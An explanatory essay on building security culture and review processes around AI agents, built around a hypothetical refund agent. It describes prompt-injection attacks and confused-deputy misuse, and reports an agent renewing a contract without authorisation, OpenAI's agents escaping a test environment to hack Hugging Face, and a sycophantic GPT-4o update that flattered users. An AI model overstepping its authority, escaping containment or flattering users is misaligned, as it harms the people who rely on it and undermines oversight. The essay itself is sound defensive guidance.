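# Building a security culture in teams that develop AI agents

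## What security culture is, and why agents make it harder

Security culture is the set of shared habits, beliefs and incentives that decide how people treat security when no rule or supervisor forces them. Every organisation has one, good or bad. It matters a good deal in teams that build AI agents. An agent is a system in which a language model (a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more of it) chooses and carries out actions through software tools. Companies use agents to write code, process invoices and answer customers. Agents read material from strangers, have credentials for other systems and act on those systems at the speed of software, so a careless choice by their developers can lose money or leak data before anyone checks. Teams try to prevent this with a handful of working practices, mostly taken from ordinary software security, though the idea behind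 them is older and comes from nuclear power.

### The parts of an agent

A hypothetical online shop runs a refund agent that reads customer emails, looks up the orders they mention and can refund up to $200 at a time without staff approval.

The model processes the input and determines the next step, but on its own it only produces text. The harness is the software that supplies the model's instructions, memory and tools and carries out its tool calls. When an email arrives, the harness passes it to the model with the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, such as to refund damaged goods within 30 days of delivery. The model outputs a request to use a tool, in this case to look up the order. The harness runs the lookup and returns the result, and the model then outputs the next request, perhaps for a $35 refund. The harness needs credentials for this, which are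 the keys or passwords that give it access to the order database and the payment system.

Least privilege is an old rule in security engineering that a person or program should have only the access its task needs. A refund agent, for example, needs to read orders and issue refunds, but it doesn't need to edit prices or open the payroll. Least privilege limits the blast radius, which is the most damage that one error or compromise can do before something stops it.

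Blast radius is easy to misjudge. The shop's $200 limit applies to each refund, not to the total, so an agent that wrongly approves 500 emailed requests overnight may have paid out $100,000 by morning. A daily cap would limit that loss if the payment system enforced it, but a line in the system prompt asking the model to be careful would not reliably do so. OpenAI, in *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), calls instructions alone a weak defence and advises companies to place controls as close as possible to the effect they limit. Blast radius also includes disclosures, which nobody can reliably take back. An agent that can both read sensitive data and send messages out has a way to leak that data, so if the shop later lets the refund agent write back to customers, the blast radius grows even though the refund limit stays the same.

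### Where ordinary habits stop working

OpenAI compares how an employee, a conventional program and an agent would each handle the same invoices. Partway through the work, a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. The employee sees that renewing it is a new commitment and asks someone. The program stops because its rules do not cover the case. The agent may infer that renewing the subscription would help it process the invoices, and try to pay. The vendor and the amount may be within its limits, but nobody authorised it to enter a contract. Much of what developers know about keeping software safe is based on programs that stop in such cases.

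In testing, for example, developers are used to software that gives the same output for the same input, so one passed test is enough until somebody changes the code. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain warn that agents may act differently even when two prompts appear identical. The model's output varies partly by chance and partly because the rest of its input may differ. A passed test is therefore only evidence about how often the agent fails. Suppose the refund agent wrongly pays a refund for one in every hundred emails of a particular kind. If the runs are independent, one test will miss the fault 99 per cent of the time, and twenty tests will all miss it about 82 per cent of the time. The team would need roughly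 300 tests to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the fault at least once.

Agents are also harder to secure because a language model receives both the developer's system prompt and a stranger's email as text, and has no fully reliable way to distinguish which instructions it should follow. An ordinary program, by contrast, stores whatever a customer types into the comment box of a refund form as a comment. Prompt injection is text, placed in material the agent reads, that exploits this weakness to make the agent follow an outsider's instructions. A customer might add a paragraph to an email stating that the shop's manager has already approved a $200 refund and that the agent should skip the order check. ASD's ACSC and its partners give the example of a phishing email whose hidden prompt gets an email-monitoring agent to download malware. They recommend filters for such text, but expect input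 controls to mitigate the problem only partially. The shop's developers therefore have to suspect everything the agent reads, including text that doesn't look like a message, such as the delivery note a customer filled in at the checkout.

Injection matters more when the agent has more power than the person writing to it. A customer can't issue a refund, but the agent can, so a customer who talks it into one is using the shop's authority. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, a trusted program that someone with fewer rights manipulates into using its rights for them. ASD's ACSC illustrates this with a procurement agent that has broad access to finance, email and contracts, because the organisation wanted to reduce friction and reviewed its permissions only once, at the start. An attacker who takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow can then alter contracts and approve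 payments, and the logs look legitimate because every action is recorded under a trusted name. The scenario is hypothetical, so it doesn't show how often this happens, but the shortcut is easy to take. A developer in a hurry might connect the refund agent with a support manager's login. The agent could then do whatever the manager can do, and the logs would attribute its actions to the manager.

The last difficulty is that an agent's behavior can change when its code does not. Software teams generally review a system closely when its code changes, and leave it alone otherwise. But the refund agent can start behaving differently because the supplier has replaced the model with a newer version, or because somebody in customer service has reworded a sentence of the system prompt. The tools can change too. OpenAI notes that a connector that can only read data today may gain the ability to write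 it after an update. Reviewing the shop's own code will not catch any of these changes.

ASD's ACSC and its partners want organisations to handle agents within their existing security frameworks rather than as a separate discipline, and to use them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. It is debatable whether a refund agent qualifies. In its checklist for security chiefs, OpenAI asks for an independent check before an agent sends funds, and a shop that lets its agent pay up to $200 without approval has at best replaced that check with a limit. That may be sensible for small refunds, but it matters whether somebody weighed the trade-off or the limit was simply left over from the first prototype.

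### Culture, compliance and controls

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published six principles for building a healthy security culture in *Growing positive security cultures* (2025). It describes cyber security culture as the "collective understanding of what is normal and valued in ..." with regard to security (quoted in Computer Weekly). This is close to the definition at the start of this section but leaves out incentives, which probably affect what people do on a busy day as much as their beliefs do.

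Security culture is easy to confuse with technical controls and compliance. A technical control works regardless of what anyone believes. For example, the payment system rejects a refund of $201. Compliance means meeting a stated requirement and being able to show it. The shop might require two people to sign off on every edit to the system prompt, and keep the signatures. Culture determines whether the second person reads the edit before signing, even when the team is rushing to finish before a sale. It also determines whether a developer who notices three odd refunds in the log mentions them, which a rule is unlikely to cover.

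Compliance matters too. *DASP* (Larios-Vargas, Elazhary and colleagues, 2022), a study of why developers do or do not adopt security practices, reports that security is often no concern until employers or users impose it. The researchers interviewed 28 software practitioners and sorted the answers with a model from behavioural science, in which people act only if they have the capability, the opportunity and the motivation. Training supplies capability, but opportunity and motivation depend heavily on the people around a developer. Colleagues who take security seriously remind a developer why the extra effort is worthwhile, and managers who will not make time for it leave the developer frustrated. The engineers in the sample came from the researchers' own industry contacts, and interviews record what people believe motivates them, so the study is more useful for suggesting what to investigate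 than for showing what works.

In *Creating the right organisational culture for cyber security*, Kate R, the NCSC's sociotechnical lead, writes that the profession is still learning how to change culture systematically and needs to look past visible behaviour to the more fundamental factors underneath.

### Where the idea comes from

In April 1986 a reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded. Later that year a group of experts advising the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term "safety culture" in its report on the accident. In the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), the group defined it as the characteristics and attitudes of organisations and individuals that ensure safety issues get, as an overriding priority, the attention their significance warrants. The group wrote that good practices were essential but not sufficient "if applied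 mechanically". It also predicted that everyone in the industry would respond to its description of a good safety culture by insisting that they already did all this.

The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1993) concluded that the accident resulted from a deficient safety culture, both at the plant and throughout the Soviet bodies that designed, ran and regulated reactors. Regulations seem to have contained many of the requirements of a safety culture, but nobody enforced them. In 1983, people at another plant, Ignalina, discovered a fault in the design of the control rods. Nobody corrected it or checked whether the other plants with the same type of reactor knew about it, and three years later it probably contributed decisively to the explosion. Sociologists call the way groups grow used to known faults the normalisation of deviance. The report also shifted much of the blame from the operators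 to the physics and design of the reactor, and a judgement that experts reach after a disaster cannot show how much a better culture would have prevented.

Other researchers studied organisations that seldom fail. For *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) spent time aboard US Navy aircraft carriers, where young and largely inexperienced crews launch and land jets in very little space. Even the lowest-ranked sailor on the flight deck had the authority, and the obligation, to suspend flight operations at once under the proper circumstances, without asking a superior, though the researchers had expected a strict chain of command. Officers might review or criticise the decision later, but they did not penalise a sailor for being wrong, and often congratulated one in public for being right. The counterpart at the shop would be a new support worker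 who may switch the refund agent off on a suspicion, without being penalised if the suspicion was mistaken. Rochlin and colleagues called their conclusions preliminary and had yet to compare the carriers with other kinds of organisation. Their account shows that a steep hierarchy can accommodate such a rule, but not that the rule made the carriers safe.

Edmondson (1999) examines why people so often keep quiet in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*. Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that members can take interpersonal risks, such as admitting an error or asking for help, without the others embarrassing or punishing them. Edmondson studied 51 teams in one manufacturing company. Teams with more psychological safety sought more feedback, talked more about mistakes and experimented more, which the study calls learning behaviour. A team's confidence in its own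 ability had no separate association with learning behaviour once the analysis took psychological safety into account. These findings are associations within a single firm, and psychological safety and learning behaviour could each increase the other.

An earlier study by Edmondson shows this contrast between hospital teams. A nurse in one team said that "you're never afraid to tell the Nurse Manager" about a mistake, while a nurse in another team at the same hospital said "You get put on trial!" Edmondson told Harvard Magazine that the effect belongs to small work groups, typically of four to 20 people, rather than to the whole organisation. If that holds for software companies, the shop may have one team that reports every odd refund and another that reports none, under the same policy. The NCSC's *The cyber security culture iceberg* includes a principle much like Edmondson's, that people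 should feel able to report security problems without fear of repercussions.

### How the practices connect

Teams that build agents try to make all this routine through practices that inform one another. Before release, a review board examines the refund agent and can approve, limit or refuse its deployment. The board cannot work alongside every developer, so a security champion, a member of the product team who spends part of their time on its security, brings some of that expertise to daily work. Reviewers check changes to the system prompt or model before they are made. In red-team exercises, colleagues or outsiders attack the agent to find what the reviewers missed. Staff report incidents and near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. The team then analyses them in a written postmortem, without punishing anyone for honest error, and the board uses the lessons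 in its next review.

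## Review boards: deciding whether an agent may be deployed

A large company may give its agent security review board full-time staff and a weekly meeting. At the shop, the board might be three people who meet when a team has an agent to launch. They need to find out the worst harm the refund agent could do, decide whether the shop can accept that risk, and make sure that any conditions they set are met.

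Companies that develop language models have similar boards, but those mostly judge models, asking whether a new model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon, and whether its safeguards are good enough for release. The shop rents its model, so its board judges a deployment, meaning the model together with particular tools, credentials and customers. The shop can't leave this to the model's developer, because a model that has passed every test at OpenAI can still empty the shop's account if somebody connects it to the payment system without a limit.

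### The register and the intake form

A board can't review an agent it doesn't know about, so the process starts with a register of every agent in the company. In its guide for enterprises, OpenAI advises security chiefs to record each agent's accountable owner and business purpose, the systems and data it can reach, and the actions it can take. The advice covers pilots as well as finished agents, which is sensible because a pilot may already hold real credentials.

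The owner should be one named person. If the entry reads "customer service team", a support worker who sees odd refunds at midnight has nobody to call. Owners also change jobs, and an agent left without one should lose its credentials until someone takes it over. OpenAI recommends a similar inventory for tools that lists each tool's owner, its expected effect and the agents that may use it. When the shop adds a function to its order database, it can then look up which agents have gained that function.

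The product team also fills in an intake form, which gives the reviewers their first picture of the agent. The shop's might look like this:

| Heading | Entry for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Refund damaged goods within 30 days of delivery |
| Data it reads | Customer emails; orders, with names, addresses and delivery notes |
| Text from strangers | Emails and delivery notes |
| Tools | Look up an order; issue a refund of up to $200 |
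| Credentials | Its own account, with read access to orders and permission to issue refunds |
| Reversibility | Lookups change nothing; the shop may not recover a wrong refund |
| How to stop it | The support lead disables the agent's account in the payment system |

Teams can easily misjudge which of an agent's actions are reversible. A developer may describe refunds as reversible because the payment system has a cancel button, but cancelling does little once a thief has withdrawn the money. Similarly, a developer who has connected the agent with a support manager's login will probably describe what the agent is meant to do with it, but the reviewers need to know everything the login permits.

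### What the agent could lose in a day

OpenAI suggests comparing agents by their "maximum completed effect", the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before somebody or something else has to make an independent decision. For the refund agent, that is $400,000 a day, the amount it would pay out without anyone approving it if each of the shop's 2,000 daily emails led to a refund at the $200 limit.

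The figure measures exposure, and the likely loss is far smaller. But an attacker chooses when to try prompt injection and can reuse whatever works, so the team has no good way to estimate how often it will succeed. Exposure is therefore the safer number to plan with. Even that figure may be too low, because it assumes one refund per email and an ordinary day's volume of email. The loss could be larger if the harness lets the agent issue two refunds for one email, or if an attacker sends 10,000 emails.

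Suppose the payment system stops paying once the agent's refunds for the day reach $5,000. The exposure falls from $400,000 to $5,000, and it no longer depends on how many emails arrive or how the model responds to them. If the shop makes about 100 legitimate refunds a day, averaging $35 each, they total about $3,500, which leaves about $1,500 under the cap.

If the cap resets at midnight, a thief can take $5,000 just before and another $5,000 just after, so the limit should apply to any 24-hour period. The loss also depends on how quickly someone notices. Over three unattended days, the capped agent could lose $15,000 and the uncapped one $1.2 million. A thief who uses up the allowance by nine in the morning also blocks every legitimate refund until the next day. The shop therefore needs an alert at, say, $4,000 and staff who can take over the queue.

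Boards use figures like these to sort agents into risk tiers, so that they can spend most of their time on the agents that could do most harm. A simple scheme for the shop could have three tiers:

| Tier | What puts an agent in it | Who decides | Target time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | It reads no customer records and can change nothing | The owner, by registering it | Same day |
| Medium | It reads customer records, or could lose up to $10,000 a day | One security reviewer | Three working days |
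| High | It could lose more than $10,000 a day, or could send customer records outside the shop | The full board | Two weeks |

An agent goes into the highest tier for which it meets any condition. Without the cap, the refund agent is in the high tier because it could lose $400,000 a day, and with the cap it drops to medium. A smaller cap would not bring it down to low, because the agent would still read customers' names and addresses. If the shop later lets the agent write back to customers, the agent returns to the high tier whatever the cap is. The thresholds are invented, and a bank or a charity would set different ones.

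The lower tier depends entirely on the cap, so the reviewer should test the cap before relying on it. The reviewer could order 26 refunds of $200 on a copy of the payment system and check that it rejects the last one.

### From threat model to decision

A threat model is a written account of how an agent could come to do harm and what would stop it. OpenAI recommends tracing the path from untrusted text to a consequential action, then identifying the independent boundary that limits the effect. At the shop, one such path starts with an injected email about a manager's approval and ends with a payment. The only boundaries on this path are the $200 limit and the daily cap, so the reviewers should assume that the attack will sometimes work and ask whether the shop can bear the result.

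Other paths don't need an attacker. If the payment system is slow to reply, the harness may treat the request as failed and send it again, refunding the customer twice. The payment system can prevent this by limiting total refunds on an order to its price, which would also stop a dishonest customer from getting back more than they spent.

Threat modeling sometimes reveals a path that is missing from the intake form. Suppose the refund tool has a free-text reference field whose contents appear on the customer's bank statement. The agent can read other people's orders, so an email with injected instructions might get it to write somebody else's address in that field. The team had listed no way for the agent to send messages, but the field is one, and it would put the agent in the high tier until a developer replaces the free text with a fixed phrase.

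The board or reviewer can then approve the agent, approve it with limits or refuse it. Limits are only useful if someone can check them, and "the team will monitor refunds closely" is too vague to check. Better limits for the refund agent would be the $5,000 cap, its own account and two weeks in which a support worker confirms every refund, with a person responsible for each limit. When the board refuses an agent, it should state what evidence would change its mind, so that the team knows whether to redesign the agent or drop it.

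Sometimes a team can't meet a condition in time. For example, the payments engineers may need until January to build the cap, but the shop wants the agent for the Christmas sale. The board could allow the launch with a lower limit per refund and a person who checks the total every hour. Such an exception needs an end date, and the safest way to enforce it is to issue a credential that expires that day. OpenAI also prefers granting extra authority for a limited time to granting it indefinitely. If the exception continues until somebody remembers to withdraw it, the staff will get used to running the agent without its cap.

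A product team that disagrees with a refusal should be able to appeal to an executive whose own targets don't depend on the launch, and the agent should stay off during the appeal. An executive who overrules the board should put the reasons in writing and be named as the person accepting the risk. Reviewers also need to be able to go to the same executive if a manager presses them to approve an agent.

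No approval should last indefinitely. OpenAI's guide advises companies to reassess an agent when it gains new tools, data access, autonomy or a new execution environment. Teams should also reassess it on a fixed date, perhaps once a year, and after any serious incident. A change of model or system prompt can also reopen the approval if the reviewers who check such changes find that the agent now goes beyond what the board approved.

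### What governments recommend

Official guidance on agents, most of it voluntary, supports much of this procedure. In January 2026 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which recommends that organisations assess and limit an agent's risks before they deploy it. The factors to weigh include the agent's access to sensitive data, whether it can write as well as read, and whether its actions are reversible. The framework also recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, such as irreversible actions, and warns that people who approve a long series of requests may start approving them out of habit. For the shop, that risk is a reason to prefer a firm cap on refunds to a support worker who confirms them all day.

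The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) was one of the partners in the guidance from ASD's ACSC. A board that strictly followed the guidance's advice on low-risk tasks might refuse the refund agent. The guidance's example of the procurement agent is a good argument for approvals that expire.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its general AI Risk Management Framework in 2023, before agents were common. The framework includes keeping an inventory of AI systems and deciding explicitly whether deployment should proceed. NIST now has an initiative on standards for agents and has analysed public responses about their security. A company could follow this advice without a formal board, but someone would still need to make the deployment decision and have the authority to refuse.

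### Who sits on the board

The board needs people who understand the different ways an agent can cause harm. For the refund agent that means a security engineer, someone from payments who knows how refund fraud works, and someone who understands the law on customer data. The product team should present its case and answer questions, but it shouldn't vote. At least one member who doesn't work for the head of that product should be able to block the launch alone.

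A reviewer's independence depends largely on who controls their job. A security engineer whose bonus depends on the agent launching by a certain date has a reason to judge it leniently. Reviewers should also be able to test the agent and read its logs, because a team can influence the decision by choosing what to put in a summary, even if everything in it is true. A small company may have nobody independent enough, in which case it could pay an outside engineer for a day or swap reviewers with another company.

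Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, gives reviewers unusually clear authority. Chris Betz, its security chief, writes in an AWS post that the central security team does a final review of each new service or feature, and that the reviewer can approve or block every release. Security teams report directly to the chief executive, who leads a weekly meeting with Betz. If a service fails its first review, AWS tries to find out why, to catch similar problems earlier next time. Developers in the product teams, whom AWS calls Security Guardians, are supposed to raise these problems well before the final review.

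This is a company's description of itself, partly for customers, and it isn't specific to agents. Betz doesn't report how often reviewers have stopped a release or what happened afterwards. Still, a reviewer who can stop a launch has much more power than one who can only advise against it.

### Boards that judge models

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only advise. Under the April 2025 version of the company's *Preparedness Framework*, the group reviews models that might cause severe harm through biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks or AI that improves itself. It can recommend deployment, request more tests of the safeguards, or find the safeguards insufficient and recommend other conditions. The company's leaders appoint its members for one-year terms. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and may do so without the group, which cannot "filibuster". Employees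 may ask for a summary of the group's recommendation, subject to some limits, so an executive who ignored it might have to explain the decision to colleagues.

The stronger check is above the chief executive. According to OpenAI (2025), the board of directors' Safety and Security Committee can delay a major release until it has resolved any safety concerns, and under the framework the board may reverse a decision. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states that the committee belongs to the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. As a further protection, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), OpenAI agreed when it restructured as a public benefit corporation that the new corporation's directors would consider only its mission in decisions about safety and security. It is hard to judge from outside how well this works, because a committee that privately persuades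 executives to wait leaves much the same public record as one that never objects.

OpenAI's rules also let it lower its own requirements if another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm the facts, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the competitor. A shop could be similarly tempted to loosen its requirements when a rival's agent starts to pay refunds in seconds.

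These procedures were little tested in practice until 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused its largest planned run of one kind of training and began to rewrite the framework, much of which dated from 2023. In September, OpenAI announced that its Astra model was the first to trigger the tougher safeguards in its safety protocol. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails* says the threshold for those safeguards had been theoretical until then.

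The Hugging Face attack happened during testing, so a board that met only before public release would have met too late to prevent it. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use and another before public release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). As an example, the company says it held back GPT-6.1 Astra when more time was needed to meet its standards. It is less definite about who decides, writing that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group.

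A review board also depends on the people who prepare its evidence. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a dispute over whether one such team still exists. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI maintains that the team remains.

At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer oversees the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, says the policy's most important parts include the veto points it gives the chief science officer, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust over big advances in capability. The trust can appoint directors and has no financial stake in the company. But because Anthropic can change the policy at any time, Mowshowitz reads it as a plan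 rather than a set of commitments. His *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that the new version dropped Anthropic's promise to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were under control. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, defends the change as necessary for flexibility.

The frameworks that Google DeepMind and Microsoft published in February 2025 also kept these decisions inside the company. Google DeepMind's framework listed several internal councils, including an AGI Safety Council, that might approve its response to a dangerous capability. Microsoft's framework left the final decision to the executive officers responsible for AI governance or their delegates. Under the published rules of all four developers, the people who weigh the risk of releasing a model mostly work for the company that would profit from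 it.

### The GPT-4o release

A board can have good evidence and still make the wrong decision. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI withdrew it within days, and its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually candid account of the decision to release the update.

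The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before a release, OpenAI ran automated evaluations (repeatable, scored sets of tasks) and safety tests, and experts talked to the model in what staff called "vibe checks". It then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with reactions to the old version. The evaluations generally looked good and the users seemed to like the update, but some of the experts said the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

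None of the release evaluations measured sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. The expert testers had not flagged sycophancy specifically, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI relied on the favourable numbers and went ahead with the release, despite an unease that nobody could quite explain.

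The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the effect. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was indirect or came from people's impressions and the A/B tests looked good. It also began adding tests for sycophancy and planned to let volunteers try some updates early. The programmer Simon Willison thought the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the experts. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison (2025) considered the new precautions sensible.

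It is easier to see in hindsight that the testers were right. OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers had felt uneasy about an update that turned out to be fine. If this happened with most updates, a rule that any unease stops a release would have stopped nearly all of them. But the company could have waited a few days and asked the testers exactly what bothered them, without abandoning the update.

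The shop's board can do the same. Suppose the refund agent passes its evaluations, but a support worker who has tried it for an hour finds it too eager to please. The board could delay the launch for two days while the support worker writes 50 emails from insistent customers who have no right to a refund. If the agent refunds several of these customers, the board has found a fault that the evaluations missed. If it refunds none, the board has some evidence that the worry was mistaken, though a rare fault could easily fail to show up in 50 emails.

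### An outside check on an internal judgement

OpenAI learned about its mistake from users within days. A developer that underestimates the chance of a catastrophe can't count on such a warning, so it makes sense to have outsiders check its reasoning. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, checked the reasoning in a risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses, among other things, the risk that the company's models could cause catastrophic harm because they are misaligned, meaning that they have goals or tendencies their developers did not intend. The argument rests on several claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe, unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely. Anthropic concluded that the risk was low. Its previous report had rated the risk "very low", as a security blog's summary,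 *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's assessment in October. METR's best guess was that Anthropic's reassuring conclusion was right, but mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough to cause harm in such settings. METR put less trust in the safeguards and in the training meant to align the models. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If METR is right, the conclusion could become false as the models improve, and Anthropic might not notice.

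The reviewers had seen the internal version of the report, which included some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Even so, the check was limited. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they based it solely on the internal report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. It did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions in response to its comments. But reviewers who know that the company can block publication may write more cautiously, and readers can't easily tell whether they have.

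The terms soon improved. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees would get office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to its own risk assessment teams'. They could publish without Anthropic's approval, subject to limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. The next month, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) used extensive non-public data to examine another part of the August report, on the risk that AI might automate AI research. METR again agreed that the risk had been low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

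Giving outside evaluators more access has not settled the argument over their independence. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic for a companion study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic then redacted the most important evidence, saying it could help competitors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that the redactions frustrated critics who already doubted whether METR could act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs.

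The terms seem narrower at OpenAI, which announced its own programme of outside assessors in November. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. Von Arx wants outsiders to interview staff because employees can point out what the outsiders have missed. Similarly, a consultant reviewing the refund agent would probably learn more from an hour with the support workers than from the intake form.

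### When the board is too slow

A slow board can also do harm. A developer can build a simple agent in an afternoon, and if approval takes two months, some teams will launch without it. Their agents will have no registered owner, no cap and no plan for stopping them. OpenAI warns that controls which make legitimate work difficult can push users towards less governed alternatives. It gives no figures, but the mechanism is plausible, and a careful board could leave a company with more dangerous agents than a lenient one would.

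A review board's queue can grow quickly. Suppose a board meets twice a month and decides four cases each time, while teams submit 20 agents a month. The backlog grows by 12 a month, so after half a year 72 agents are waiting, and a team that joins the queue then will wait nine months. The members could work harder or meet more often, but they would probably read each case less closely.

Organizations usually match the level of review to an agent's risk. If 14 of the 20 agents are low risk, their owners can register them and start the same day. A single reviewer handles perhaps four medium-risk agents, and the board reviews the remaining two. This gives the refund agent's team a good reason to build the cap, because with it they get a decision in three days instead of two weeks.

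Teams may respond by understating their agents' risk or by splitting one agent into several, each just below a threshold. Three refund agents that can each lose $9,000 a day are all in the medium tier, though together they could lose $27,000. The shop can respond by setting one shared cap for all agents that use the payment system and checking a random sample of the agents that owners have placed in the low tier.

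The shop can also make the register hard to avoid. If the payments engineers issue credentials only to registered agents, an agent whose team skipped the review can't pay refunds. This doesn't catch an employee who pastes customer emails into a personal chatbot account, so the shop still has to look for such use. It could give people a month to register existing agents without penalty. The board should also publish how long its decisions take, and tell a team whose agent it has blocked which condition the agent failed. If the number of unregistered agents rises after the board adds a requirement, the requirement may be doing more harm than good, although the number can also rise because somebody has started looking for them.

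## Security champions inside product teams

Much of what slows down a review board is work that the product team could have done earlier. If the refund team's intake form doesn't mention the free-text field that appears on bank statements, the reviewers have to find it themselves, send the form back and read it a second time. A security champion on the team, such as one of the developers who built the refund agent, can catch the omission first. The champion keeps their ordinary job but spends half a day a week reviewing the agent roughly as the board would, and knows which specialist to call when something seems wrong.

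### Few specialists, many developers

Companies have far more developers than security specialists. The Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM), a study now run by the software security company Black Duck, has tracked firms' software security practices since 2008. The 130 firms in the *BSIMM14 Report* (2023) had about 3,600 software security specialists for 270,000 developers, or one for every 75. They also had about 7,500 security champions. Other firms probably have fewer specialists per developer, because the firms in the study cared enough about software security to let assessors interview them.

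At AWS, product teams grew faster than the security team no matter how many security experts the company hired. The shortage of experts is also only part of the problem. Mattukat, Langstrof and Lichter (2025) interviewed 19 experts at 12 companies for *Challenges in Developing Secure Software* and concluded that the main difficulties were complexity, poor awareness of security and unsuitable processes, and that a lack of skilled staff made these worse. A champion can raise a team's awareness but can do little about complexity, such as a payment system that nobody fully understands.

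Suppose a company has 100 product teams, and one champion in each spends 10 per cent of their time on security. Together they provide the equivalent of ten full-time posts. That is a lot for a company that might otherwise employ three or four specialists, but it is not the same as hiring ten more. Each champion has about four hours a week, and if one of those goes on training and meetings, only 7.5 posts are left for security work. Champions also know less about security than specialists, though more about their own product. The company also loses ten posts' worth of product work.

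AWS asks less of its champions, the Security Guardians. They spend an average of 3.5 hours a month on the role and about four more on each security review, according to AWS's *How to build a Security Guardians program to distribute security ownership*. If each of the 100 teams had one review a quarter, the role would take about 480 hours a month in total, or three full-time posts.

### Setting up a programme

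A programme needs an executive's support from the start, because a product manager with deadlines controls the champion's time. At the shop, the head of engineering would tell the refund team's manager to plan half a day less product work each week. *Four Approaches to Security Champions Programs*, from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, describes a company that introduced champions mainly to show stakeholders some progress. The company gave its champions no training, time or budget, and the programme failed.

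A company can find champions by asking for volunteers, approaching people who stood out in an introductory security course, or assigning somebody in every team. Forrester's *Four Things You Should Know About Security Champions Networks (But Probably Don’t)* (2026) reports that 83 per cent of effective programmes rely on volunteers, but without the share among ineffective programmes, the figure can't show that volunteers are the reason. Relying on volunteers also leaves some teams without a champion, and the team with the riskiest agent may be one of them. The UK Health Security Agency avoids this by requiring every delivery team to nominate at least one champion and support them with time and training (*Security champions*, 2025). A team scores amber if its champion exists only in name and red if it has none.

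Advisers disagree about who suits the role. SAFECode, an industry association, warns against choosing a product owner, a Scrum Master (the person who keeps a team's planning process running), or anyone who already has several jobs. Black Duck considers Scrum Masters particularly useful because they are good at spotting where a process causes friction. Both could be right, since the time a Scrum Master has for the role depends on how many teams they support and how busy those teams are.

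Once a product team has a security champion, it should include the champion's security hours in its plan like any other work. In OWASP SAMM, a model for assessing how well a company secures its software, each champion has a set number of hours a week. Without a fixed number, champions put off security work until a quiet week, which may not come for months.

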